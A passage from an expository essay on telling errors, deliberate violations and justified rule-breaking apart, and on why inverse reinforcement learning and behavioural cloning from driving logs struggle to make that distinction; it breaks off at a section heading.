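A machine that learned from the survivors should conclude that people ought to follow muster instructions unless fire threatens the muster point or the way to it, rather than that people ought to ignore the instructions. To learn this, the machine would need a record of where the fire was as well as where people went.

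### Exceptions, justifications and excuses

Three different things can look like a justified violation. The person may have used an exception that the rule already contains. They may have broken a rule that did apply, but for a good enough reason. Or they may have done the wrong thing with a good excuse.

| Case | Did the person break the rule? | Was the act wrong? | Is the person to blame? | Example |
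|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in exception | No | No | No | Crosses a solid line to pass a parked van, where the rule permits it |
| Justified breach | Yes | No | No | Crosses the stop line on red to free an ambulance, where no exception covers this |
| Excuse | Yes | Yes | No, or less than usual | Runs a red light that a tree had hidden |
| Unjustified violation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs a red light to save time |

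Under the British Highway Code, drivers must not cross double white lines when the nearer line is solid. There is an exception if the road is clear and they need to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 miles an hour or less. A driver who crosses the line on a clear road to pass a parked van has therefore not broken the rule. A program given only the short version, "do not cross a solid line", would wrongly record a violation.

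The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses in "A Plea for Excuses" (1956). Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but accepts only part of the responsibility, or none. Austin thought that few excuses clear a person completely. For instance, a driver who runs a red light through inattention did not mean to, but drivers are supposed to pay attention.

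Austin also showed that there are different kinds of excuse. Suppose you and I keep donkeys in the same field, and I decide to shoot mine. If I take careful aim at a donkey that turns out to be yours, I have shot it by mistake. If I aim at my own, but the animals move as I fire and I hit yours, I have shot it by accident. In the first case my plan rested on a false belief, and in the second its execution went wrong. This is close to the distinction between mistakes and slips. Neither excuse justifies shooting your donkey, so a learner should not copy an excused act.

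Lawyers deal with justified breaches under the defence of necessity. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, on which many US states have drawn, justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid a harm, if that harm is greater than the one the law was meant to prevent. The defence is unavailable if the legislature has plainly ruled it out. English courts have been more reluctant to accept it. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), they refused it to two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy to stay alive.

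In *Buckoke v Greater London Council*, a 1971 English case about fire engines and red lights, the judge Lord Denning imagined a fire engine reaching a red light while a man stood at the upstairs window of a burning house 200 yards down an empty road. Denning accepted that the driver would have no defence in law if he went through, but said that nobody should prosecute such a driver, who deserved congratulations. British regulations now let emergency vehicles pass a red light if stopping would hinder their work and they endanger nobody. The driver's action would have been a justified breach in 1971, but the same action now falls under an exception built into the rule.

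The exception does not cover the car in front of the emergency vehicle. A developer therefore cannot sort violations permanently. The right category depends on the year, the place, and whether the developer is asking about law or morality.

### Outcome, knowledge or the rule-maker's consent

A breach is justified if it was right in the circumstances, which we could judge by how things turned out, by what the person knew, or by what the people who made the rule would accept. These standards usually agree, so it helps to test them on a contrived case. A driver waiting at a red light loses patience and drives through. He has not noticed the ambulance behind him, which now has a clear road.

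His act was right if judged by its outcome. People often judge this way, especially in war. Nelson put his telescope to his blind eye, disregarded an order to disengage, and won the Battle of Copenhagen. Reason remarks that usually only the result of a battle determines whether such a deviation was correct. Hudson and colleagues observe the same in industry, where a deliberate departure from procedure may count as a violation if it goes wrong and as initiative if it succeeds.

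This standard makes justification depend on luck. It counts the impatient driver as justified, even though that driver would have gone through without an ambulance there. By the same standard, a considerate driver who edged carefully over the line to let an ambulance pass would have acted wrongly if a speeding motorcyclist then hit them.

Mascini (2005), in *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*, argues that knowing the outcome distorts judgement in both directions. Investigators of a disaster overestimate human error, because they know where events were leading and the people involved did not. Researchers who study organisations with no accidents tend to underestimate it. As an example of how to avoid this, he cites Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Vaughan relied mainly on documents about decisions made before the explosion,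 and tried to forget that it had happened. She concluded that the explosion happened because people conformed to a culture that insisted on scientific proof, and so did not take seriously the vague signs of trouble with the rocket seals in cold weather. The usual explanation had been that managers broke safety rules.

Mascini proposes judging violations by the risks they involved, and blaming people only if they took a risk deliberately and could have avoided it. He applied this test to a Dutch coke factory with about 270 permanent staff, where he accompanied the shifts for a month and later interviewed 69 people. One repairman told him about going back to an oven to grind two remaining bolts, in a hall with gas pipes, without his hoses and fire extinguisher. He had left them at another oven and could not be bothered to drag them back. Even if nothing caught fire, he would be to blame under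 Mascini's test, because he took the risk knowingly and could easily have avoided it.

This verdict seems right. It matters for driving data because almost every violation ends harmlessly, so a developer who judged violations by their outcomes would approve nearly all of them.

The impatient driver was wrong, judged by what he knew, because the ambulance played no part in his decision. English judges reached a similar verdict in *R v Dadson* (1850). A constable had shot a fleeing thief, which was lawful only if the thief was a felon. The thief's earlier convictions made him one, but the constable did not know about them, and the court upheld the constable's conviction. Legal theorists still disagree about such cases. Paul Robinson has argued that justification depends on whether the act was in fact right, though he would allow punishment for attempting a wrong. George Fletcher replied that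 a person can claim a justification only if they acted for the reason that justifies the act.

A standard based on knowledge must also require beliefs to be reasonable in some sense. Otherwise, an overconfident driver who sincerely thinks speeding is safe would always be justified. The standard is also hard to apply, because what people knew and intended is hard to establish afterwards. In *Rationalizing Violation*, Busby and Iszatt-White treat intentions largely as something people claim for themselves and attribute to others when they have to explain what happened. If the impatient driver later learns about the ambulance, he has an incentive to say he was making way for it.

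Under the remaining standard, breaking a rule is justified if the rule-maker would accept it. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) defends a broader version as an account of how people think. A rule saves everyone from having to work out the best action each time, so it will sometimes give the wrong answer in cases nobody foresaw. To decide whether to break it, people imagine a negotiation among everyone affected and ask whether they would agree. Suppose an employee must send a progress report to a supervisor by 5 pm on Friday, but spends the whole day helping that supervisor with an emergency. The supervisor would surely agree to a late report. If the supervisor were away and the report was due to a more senior manager, agreement would be much less likely.

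The people who wrote the muster rule on Piper Alpha would presumably have accepted the divers' decision to break it. For the impatient driver, the answer depends on whether the rule-maker has to approve the act or the policy behind it. A traffic authority might well accept a car crossing the line when an ambulance is stuck behind it, although the British one apparently does not. No authority would accept the driver's actual policy of going through whenever he got tired of waiting.

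For machine learning, it is best to treat the act separately from the driver's reason for it. If the recording shows the ambulance and making way was right there, the impatient driver's entry is a usable example of what to do when an ambulance is stuck at a red light. But it would be a serious error to infer from this that he cares about ambulances, or to trust what he does at the next junction.

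### What people accept in experiments

Nobody can ask the rule-maker about every case, so researchers have studied when ordinary people accept rule-breaking. Much of this work is about queues, because almost everyone knows the rule against jumping them and can think of exceptions.

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 301 people who passed an attention check, out of 407 recruited online. Each participant read about a queue at a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In every scenario, somebody had a reason to skip the queue, such as having dropped a soup spoon or needing to vomit. Participants said whether this was acceptable, yes or no. They also rated how much better or worse off the person cutting in and the people waiting would be, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. Half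 of them gave these ratings before judging the scenarios and half afterwards, but the order made no detectable difference to their judgements.

The proportion of people who said cutting in was acceptable varied by degrees from scenario to scenario. If people had simply applied the rule "no cutting in", they would have rejected every scenario. If they had followed a rule with one exception, for anyone who did not want the main service, such as a customer who needed only a clean spoon, they would have accepted some scenarios unanimously and rejected the rest.

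In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested language models using a version of this study with 403 participants. Of 86 people, 76 would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar order without waiting, while only 4 would let a traveller skip the queue because of a flight in three hours.

Of the ratings, the one for what would happen if everyone did the same was most closely related to people's judgements. The benefit to the person cutting in seemed to have no effect, which is surprising because people so readily made way for the diabetic. Perhaps people respond to urgent need, which a general scale of "better off" and "worse off" measures poorly.

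Asking "what if everyone felt free to do that?" is called universalization. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied it in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, telling participants what would follow if, say, many villagers adopted a new fishing hook. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) tested whether people reason this way unprompted. They made 39 short videos of a game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the queue to get it faster. On some maps, everyone could have walked straight to the water, while on others they would have blocked one another in a narrow passage.

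The researchers recruited 49 people to rate how acceptable the character's behaviour was, and excluded ten who failed control questions. To predict the ratings, they simulated what would happen if all eight characters headed for the water by the shortest path, with a little randomness. If *Q* is the total time that the eight characters need when everyone queues, *F* the total when everyone feels free to leave, and *L* the time that the last character needs in the queue, then

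universalizability = (*Q* − *F*) / *L*

A positive value means that the group would save time overall if nobody queued. Replacing *F* with the total time when only one character leaves gives the actual effect on everyone's welfare. Kwon and colleagues also measured how many places in the queue and how much time other characters lost, and how unequal the waiting became.

All five measures together had a correlation of .89 with the average ratings, and leaving out universalizability reduced this to .84. The difference is modest, but the role of universalizability is clearer on some individual maps. On one, a character sneaked to the front and into a narrow path. This slightly harmed a few others but saved time overall. Everyone would have got stuck if they had all done it, and participants judged it wrong.

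The study used only 39 maps and its measures overlap, so it can't establish exactly how much weight each consideration carries. For instance, when all five are in the equation, people appear more approving when others lost more time, though that result is not statistically significant. The experiment does show that neither "never leave the queue" nor "do whatever works out best this time" describes how people judge.

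### Where people disagree

No participant in Kwon and colleagues' study objected to every departure from the queue, but their reasoning differed. When the researchers analysed each person separately, universalizability helped predict the ratings of 64 percent, lost places those of 59 percent, and overall welfare those of 51 percent. The percentages total more than 100 because many people used several considerations. Someone who cares mainly about lost places may condemn an act that someone concerned with total waiting time would approve.

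Disagreement persists even when the stakes are very high. Levine and colleagues invented a man called Hank, whom a stranger asks to damage a neighbour's property without permission. Jin and colleagues report that only 2 of 60 people thought Hank could break all the neighbour's windows for 100 dollars. When the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son unless Hank painted over a mural by the neighbour's daughter, 52 of 60 accepted it, but eight still did not.

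People also differ about what a rule's purpose implies. In another of Jin and colleagues' scenarios, a summer camp prohibits jumping into the pool with a big splash because the water could ruin some artwork. One small child jumps quietly but still makes a big splash. Her quietness is irrelevant to the rule's purpose, yet 19 of 60 people would let her jump. Jin and colleagues reduce such answers to a single label, "permissible" or "not permissible", which is convenient for testing a model but hides the minority view.

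The participants in Jin and colleagues' data all lived in the United States, and they were judging stories, so nobody had to wait longer when they approved of someone cutting in line. People who are late for work or standing at the back of a real line may well be less willing to approve.

In workplaces, judgments of rule-breaking also depend on the observer's position. Gill's *Rule Breaking in Organizations* reviews 254 publications and finds that researchers often treat the difference between constructive and destructive rule-breaking as obvious, although it is frequently subjective. The rule-breaker and witnesses may classify the same act differently, and some have more influence over which description prevails. A supervisor might report a worker for recklessness when colleagues would have praised the worker for getting the job done. A machine trained only on the supervisor's reports will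 learn the supervisor's view of which violations were justified.

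## Whether a record of behaviour can tell them apart

Developers would like to sort errors, violations and justified deviations using driving logs alone, because logs are plentiful and drivers seldom explain themselves. One recorded act is very little evidence. Many acts by many drivers help more, but even knowing what a driver would do in every situation would not be enough to determine what the driver wants.

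### One recorded act

Some driving schools train beginners in simulators with a virtual instructor, a program that detects failures and gives feedback. The program should respond differently to errors and violations, because trainees who make errors need practice and those who commit violations need a different attitude. *Violations and errors during simulation-based driver training* (De Winter, Wieringa and colleagues, 2007) gives three reasons why this is difficult.

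The program cannot observe drivers' intentions, and it has no accepted standard of normal driving to measure departures against. Traffic law cannot serve as that standard, because under it even an inattentive driver is a violator. A driver can also commit a violation and an error together, for example by speeding and steering badly.

De Winter and colleagues mention two shortcuts, both from the traffic psychologist Rothengatter. One is to treat every departure from the norm as intentional, which would always misjudge inattentive drivers. The other is to treat a departure as intentional only if it is typical of a certain group of drivers. If men often follow too closely, for instance, the program would classify a man's close following as intentional. This is a sensible first guess, but a particular man may have misjudged the gap.

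### Many acts by many drivers

If the distinction found in questionnaires also holds for recorded driving, trainees who drift out of their lane should be prone to other errors, and those who speed should be prone to other violations. De Winter and colleagues looked for this pattern in eight months of data from simulators at 42 Dutch driving schools. They analysed 520 trainees, about 20 years old on average, who had completed all 15 lessons in the standard order, in a course that included nearly six hours of simulated driving. The virtual instructor assessed 20 tasks, such as changing lanes on a motorway, and recorded 52 kinds of failure, many of which were breaches of a fixed threshold.

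The researchers counted how often each trainee failed in each way, then applied factor analysis, which others had used on the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire. One factor consisted mostly of speeding, following too closely and breaking rules about the clutch. The other consisted mostly of poor control of the car. The researchers interpreted the first as violations and the second as errors. The numbers below show how strongly some of the failures were related to each factor, on a scale from −1 to 1.

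| Failure | Violation factor | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving more than 5 km/h too fast on a motorway | .72 | .06 |
| Moving the clutch too quickly when changing gear | .68 | −.09 |
| Following less than a second behind another car on a motorway | .62 | −.01 |
| Drifting off line in a bend while the computer controls the speed | −.13 | .59 |
| Using the wrong pedal or gear when driving away | .02 | .23 |
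| Approaching a red light too fast | .09 | .24 |

Approaching a red light too fast was more closely related to the error factor, although it sounds like a violation. The researchers attributed this to the simulator, where traffic lights were hard to see and often disappeared behind the image of the rear-view mirror. If the lights had been clearer, the same behaviour might well have correlated with speeding. So a program can't learn that a certain kind of act is always an error, because this depends partly on what the drivers could see.

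The two factors accounted for only 11.9 percent of the variance in the failures, 7.35 percent for violations and 4.52 percent for errors. The rest was random or specific to particular tasks. Stalling the engine, for example, was fairly rare and seemed to happen to anyone once in a while. Leaving out the 34 kinds of failure that correlated only weakly with all the others would raise the share to 25.3 percent. The researchers extracted two factors because they were interested in errors and violations. A plot of the factors' sizes supported that number, but another standard test indicated eight factors, which the researchers found hard to interpret.

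A more serious limitation is that researchers have to name the factors that factor analysis finds. De Winter and colleagues did not measure intention, and they acknowledge that they needed earlier questionnaire results, in which drivers had reported their own intent, to interpret the factors. Without those results, "haste" would have been an equally good name for the first factor. Trainees who completed tasks quickly had much higher violation scores (a correlation of .71) and somewhat lower error scores (−.24). They also attempted more tasks in the same time, which gave them more chances to fail.

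The researchers' main evidence for their labels is a comparison of men and women. As in questionnaires, men scored higher on violations, by .83 standard deviations, and women on errors, by .81. Across the 52 kinds of failure, the more a failure belonged to the violation factor rather than the error factor, the more typical it was of men, with a correlation of .97. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because if men score higher on one factor and lower on the other by about the same amount, the failures that make up the factors will tend to show the same pattern, whatever the factors measure. The men may simply have been faster and more practised, since the researchers suggest that many had already controlled cars in computer games.

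A failure that persists while a driver's skill improves is also more likely to be deliberate than one that fades. In one exercise, the computer controlled the speed and trainees only had to stay in the middle of a winding lane. Each time their practice time doubled, their error rate fell by a quarter or slightly more. In another, they repeatedly drove away and stopped on an endless straight road at their own pace. They sped up with practice, and they moved the clutch too quickly more times per minute. But they were also driving away more often per minute, so they may not have committed more violations per attempt.

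The study provides no evidence about justified deviations. The virtual instructor failed trainees who crossed a threshold, whatever their reason, so it would presumably have counted leaving the lane to avoid a collision as an error.

### Everything one driver would do

Even far more data would not let a program work out what a driver wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the program would still be unable to do so if it knew the driver's entire policy, meaning what the driver would do in every possible situation, and also knew how the world would respond.

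They describe a person as a pair. The reward, *R*, scores every action in every situation. The planner, *p*, turns the reward into a policy, and contains all of the person's skill, bias, forgetfulness and false beliefs. If π is the policy that the program has observed, then a pair fits the person when

*p*(*R*) = π

In these terms, running a red light is intentional if the reward favours it, and an error if the reward favours stopping but the planner fails to produce a stop. To separate errors from intentions, a program must therefore find the right pair of reward and planner.

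The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward *R*, some planner *p* produces π when given *R*. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. The program sees the planner act only on the reward that the person actually has, so it cannot check what the planner would do with another. It therefore cannot rule this planner out from behaviour alone, even though nobody believes that people would behave the same way whatever they wanted.

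The table below lists five of the possible explanations for why a driver might always stop at red lights by day and always run them at night. The last column describes a machine that adopts the driver's reward and pursues it competently.

| What the driver wants | How the driver plans | What the machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| To save time without a crash or a fine | Well, and knows that the roads are empty at night | Run red lights wherever it expects no crash or fine |
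| To stop at every red light | Badly, and overlooks the lights in the dark | Stop at every red light |
| Nothing (every action scores 0) | Follows a fixed routine of stopping by day and going at night | Anything at all |
| To follow that routine (1 for obeying it, 0 otherwise) | Picks the action with the highest score | Copy the driver |
| To avoid that routine (−1 for obeying it, 0 otherwise) | Picks the action with the lowest score | Run red lights by day and stop at night |

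The driver commits a violation in the first explanation and an error in the second. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the last three degenerate, and can construct such pairs for any policy. All five explanations predict exactly the same driving, so watching the driver for longer would not help tell them apart.

Reward inference also has a more familiar ambiguity, which arises even if the person plans well. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour determines a reward only up to a "potential", an arbitrary bonus attached to each situation. Suppose the reward gave the driver ten points for reaching a junction and took them away when the driver left, with an adjustment for any discounting of the future. The best way to drive would stay the same, so nobody could detect the ten points from the driving. Unlike the rewards in the table, which lead to opposite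 actions, these rewards all lead to the same actions, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the machine drives under the same conditions.

A machine that assumes nothing about the planner could lose a lot of reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues about "regret", the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. Whatever policy such a machine adopts, its regret under some reward is at least half of the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

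### Why simplicity does not help

Researchers usually deal with results like this by preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, a thousand zeros are simpler than a thousand random digits. The strange explanations in the table are among the simplest, so Occam's razor does not rule them out.

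To see why, take any pair (*p*, *R*) that fits the driver. Applying *p* to *R* produces the policy, so anyone with a program for the pair can obtain the policy with very little extra code. A few more lines turn the policy into a planner that ignores its reward, or into a reward for obeying the policy. If *K* is the length of the shortest program, then

*K*(degenerate pair) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*

where *c* is the length of the extra code. Since this holds for every pair that fits, even the simplest one can beat the degenerate pairs by no more than *c*. (The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. In a rigged one, a single symbol could stand for the correct pair.)

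Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that Occam's razor would favour the degenerate pairs also requires the correct pair to be clearly more complex, but they only conjecture that it is. They point out that a correct account of a person would have to quantify every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree across and within cultures about which choices are rational, and that after centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple way to work out what people want from their behaviour.

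These points show that the correct pair is complicated, but not that something simpler would produce the same behaviour. If drivers have wants that they pursue imperfectly, the shortest program for their driving might work by representing those wants. A similar argument would also count against using simplicity in physics, where "things happen exactly as they happened" fits every observation, yet scientists still find simplicity a useful guide to the laws of nature.

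That objection does not deal with reversed wants, however. If both halves of the correct pair are reversed, the driver wants the opposite of everything and the planner chooses the action that serves those wants least, so the driving stays the same. The night driver would then want to waste time and have accidents, but would always fail. This explanation is about as short as the correct one, because "choose the action with the lowest score" is no longer than "choose the action with the highest score". Preferring simpler explanations therefore cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

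Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of complexity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, since a planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner fails too, because one half of each degenerate pair is trivial. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs in the table, but someone could build others that split the complexity more evenly.

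### What further assumptions can recover

People judge what others want every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. For example, nobody seriously thinks that the night driver wants an accident. If a few such modest assumptions are enough, a machine could learn the rest from data.

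One could assume that a person's values fit together. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people value many things as means to other things they value, so a machine can infer some of their values from those it already knows. A driver who wears a seat belt and has the brakes serviced presumably wants to stay alive, and so probably doesn't want accidents. But this inference assumes that the driver chooses sensible means, and the theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot establish this.

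Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a program could infer what a person wants under modest assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations, and either that the person plans fairly well or that the program knows what the person wants in some of the situations. Their demonstrators were simulated agents moving around small grids, where a few squares had positive or negative rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious, and others gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network learned how the agents planned, and the researchers measured how much of the maximum reward a machine would earn by pursuing the reward the program had inferred.

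| Method | Share of maximum reward, averaged over all demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Assume that the demonstrator plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from cases where the reward is known | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and reward together, starting from a good planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and reward together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last method illustrates the theorem. It was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do in new grids, but the reward it inferred was almost useless, so a developer who judged the methods by their predictions would have picked the one that was worst at inferring the reward. For demonstrators who planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4 percent of actions, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started from a good planner. The 2.6 percent figure was the same for all twelve kinds of demonstrator, which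 suggests that the network had learned to predict behaviour without using the reward, much like the degenerate planner that follows a fixed routine.

The other learning methods did well, but they were tested in a simple artificial world. The network's imprecision also lowered performance considerably. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, an exact model of the planner earned 98.1 percent, while the two learning methods earned about 87 percent. The assumption that people plan fairly well is least reliable where the program most depends on it, because it makes the program more likely to conclude that a driver who regularly overlooks lights in the dark means to run them.

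*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that estimating a language model's preferences and decision-making flaws together generally predicts the language model's choices better than assuming it has the intended preferences. This is true even when the flaws are also fitted to the data under the intended preferences. The preferences that predicted best therefore differed from the intended ones. They may be the language models' real preferences, or they may compensate for a flaw the researchers did not include, so good prediction does not show that the estimated preferences are correct.

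*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly which false assumptions about the planner do no harm. If a program assumes noisy rationality, and the person takes every available action at least occasionally, the program will find the best policy for what the person wants as long as the person's most frequent action in every situation is also the best one. Otherwise, it may not. A driver who overlooks one red light in 200 does not mislead the program, because stopping is still by far the most frequent action. But if poor eyesight makes the night driver miss most red lights after dark, the program will conclude that going is best.

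Even this result depends on the program's other assumptions being correct. Skalse and Abate show that if the program is slightly wrong about how people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to, the reward it infers is no longer guaranteed to be even roughly correct. A program that assumes overconfident drivers judge the risk accurately makes this kind of error. This is a worst-case result, and typical errors may be much smaller. But the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still little work on whether people choose badly because they cannot optimise or because they hold irrational beliefs.

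A program can also learn from imperfect people if it knows how far they may fall short. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires the developer to declare in advance how far each demonstrator may fall below the best possible score. The program then discards every reward under which a demonstrator would have fallen short by more than that. If the demonstrators are suitably varied and the bounds are accurate, the remaining rewards are close to those the program would have inferred from an ideal demonstrator, even if nobody in the data comes close to ideal.

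The result depends heavily on the bounds, however. If the developer declares the night driver to be nearly faultless, then running the lights must be roughly what this driver wants. With a generous bound, it could be an error. The developer can't estimate the bound from the data, because measuring how far people fall short requires knowing what they were trying to do. Kim and colleagues also assess all demonstrators against the same true reward. The hurried driver would therefore count as pursuing the common goal badly, although this driver actually pursues a different goal quite well. That may suit a developer who only wants a machine that drives properly, but it treats a violation as an error.

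*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning and gradually comes to do nearly as well as the best policy would. In general, a program can infer which action this person prefers in each situation, but not how strongly they prefer it to the alternatives. For example, it might learn that a trainee driver prefers to stop at red lights, but not whether the trainee considers running them slightly worse or far worse.

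The theorem applies only to behaviour, so evidence of what goes on inside a person could still help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob bets confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. Her action is the same either way. If she were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, but they would still have to know that the parts of the code meant what their names suggested.

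### Why knowing the driver's mind is not enough

Suppose some combination of assumptions and evidence lets the program learn perfectly what each of the four drivers at the junction wanted and how each planned. It can then separate the inattentive and misjudging drivers from the other two, because whether someone meant to run a red light is a fact about that person's mind. But the hurried driver and the driver who made way for the ambulance both meant to enter on red, one to save time and the other to let the ambulance through. The program can identify these motives but still can't tell that only the second was a good enough reason, because a reward measures how much a person wants something, not whether they ought to get it.

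To see that this information is missing, suppose the considerate driver moves from a town that permits drivers to cross the line for an ambulance to one that forbids it. The driver wants the same thing, believes the same things about the traffic and makes the same movement, but the legal verdict changes because the law is different. The moral verdict may stay the same, but it also requires a standard for deciding which reasons are good enough.

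Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. The comparison fits justification better than intention. Whether an ambulance is a good enough reason to cross the line is a question about what ought to be, so no camera could settle it. Whether the night driver saw the light is an ordinary fact, which a camera pointed at the driver's eyes might reveal even if the driving does not. Some questions about what people want are less factual. If someone keeps taking small pleasures now at the expense of larger ones later, whether this is a bias or a preference may be partly a matter of judgement.

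Many drivers care about rules, so their rewards are useful evidence of what they think is wrong, but they don't settle what is actually wrong. The hurried driver may feel bad about running the light, and a good enough program could detect this reluctance and infer that the driver overrode it to save time. But people can feel guilty about breaking a bad rule or comfortable about breaking a good one. Averaging over thousands of drivers would show what most of them want, which might be to drive faster than they should.

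*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no amount of data on what people chose can establish what they ought to have chosen. It considers the reply that developers could assume a moral framework and use data only to fill in the details, and objects that the framework would itself be a moral commitment. That is true, but it is hardly a reason to avoid assuming one. A developer who adopts the traffic code as the standard makes a commitment that others can inspect and criticise, which is better than leaving the standard to whatever the drivers in the log happened to do.

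The form of a reward is part of the problem. According to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), preference rankings and the numerical scores that represent them cannot represent the reasons behind a preference unless the description of each situation becomes impractically large. A developer could add "an ambulance is waiting behind" to the description and give entering on red a high score in that case, so that the program could act correctly when there is an ambulance. But the developer would already have to know that a waiting ambulance justifies entering on red and that being late for work does not.

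More logs cannot replace knowledge of what the rules permit. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this by considering two possible worlds that produce the same records but call for different actions. Suppose drivers in two towns behave identically, and all cross the stop line on red to make way for ambulances, but only one town permits it. A program given only the logs must treat the towns alike. If it recommends crossing with probability *q*, it gives the lawful answer with probability *q* in the town that permits crossing and at most 1 − *q* in the other. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so in at least one town the program is right no more than half the time, however many hours of driving the logs cover. With a copy of each town's traffic rules, the program could give the lawful answer in both.

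## What imitation does with mixed demonstrations

Behavioural cloning copies what people did without trying to infer what they wanted, so it avoids the problem of separating rewards from planners. Whether it reproduces an error, a violation or a justified deviation depends on how common that behaviour is and on what the log records about the situation.

### The average of all drivers

Suppose a log pairs each recorded situation *s* with the action *a* that the driver took. Behavioural cloning looks for the policy π that maximises

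Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

where the sum runs over every recorded pair and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy gives to that action in that situation. In other words, training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. If a situation occurs *n* times in the log, and drivers took action *a* on *n*ₐ of those occasions, the sum is largest when

π(*a* | *s*) = *n*ₐ / *n*

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the learned policy converges to the mixture of everything people did in each situation. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the result is the average of all the demonstrators' policies.

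Suppose 100 drivers approach a stop sign on a quiet street. Sixty slow down and roll through, 38 stop, and two don't notice the sign and drive straight on.

| What the driver does | Drivers | Policy that samples | Policy at temperature 0.5 | Policy that takes the commonest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls through | 60 | 60% | 71% | 100% |
| Stops | 38 | 38% | 29% | 0% |
| Drives straight on | 2 | 2% | 0.08% | 0% |

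A policy that samples chooses each action with the probability it has learned, so it reproduces all three rates. One time in 50 it drives past a sign that its cameras can see clearly, because two of the people it learned from were not paying attention. A policy that always takes the most common action never drives past the sign that way, but it also never stops. Developers can choose a policy between these two with a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

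Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy that samples its actions from the demonstrators' mix can't do better on average than the best demonstrator, since its score is the average of the demonstrators' scores. Always taking the most common action is like a majority vote, which can beat every voter if their errors differ. To test this, they trained three networks on online chess games, with the players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500. At a temperature close to zero, where a network nearly always plays the move it rates most likely, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. Most of the gain came from a few positions, presumably those where individual players blundered in different ways. The third network did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' moves were too alike, so there were fewer individual errors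 for a majority vote to remove.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, obtained a more extreme result with simulated experts writing about a fictional world. Each of 100 experts knew only a fifth of the facts and was wrong about the rest, yet a language model trained on their writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. The experts' false beliefs were independent, so the true answer was usually the most common one. But Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, in which case the most common answer may be wrong.

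Drivers also share routine violations. The 60 drivers all roll through for much the same reason, which is that stopping takes a few seconds and the street looks empty. A majority vote therefore turns a violation that most people commit into one that the machine always commits. If stopping scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a policy that samples from the drivers' actions averages 0.38, while the majority vote gets 0. The majority vote also preserves common errors. If a tree hides a sign from most drivers, the policy will ignore the sign even if the car's sensors can detect it.

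Even so, adding drivers of unknown quality can improve a planner. In *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025) took logs from self-driving research cars and treated the other vehicles on the road as additional experts. With 10,000 training scenarios, this raised the planner's score on a benchmark of difficult situations from 61.95 to as much as 72.54 out of 100 and reduced its collisions. With 1,000 scenarios, the version that scored best with 10,000 did worse than the planner without the extra data. Sonmez and colleagues acknowledge that some of these drivers may be unsafe, and leave filtering them out to future work. The score components they report are at-fault collisions, time to collision, staying on the road, comfort and progress, which would not show whether the planner had also learned to roll through stop signs.

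### When the log leaves out the reason

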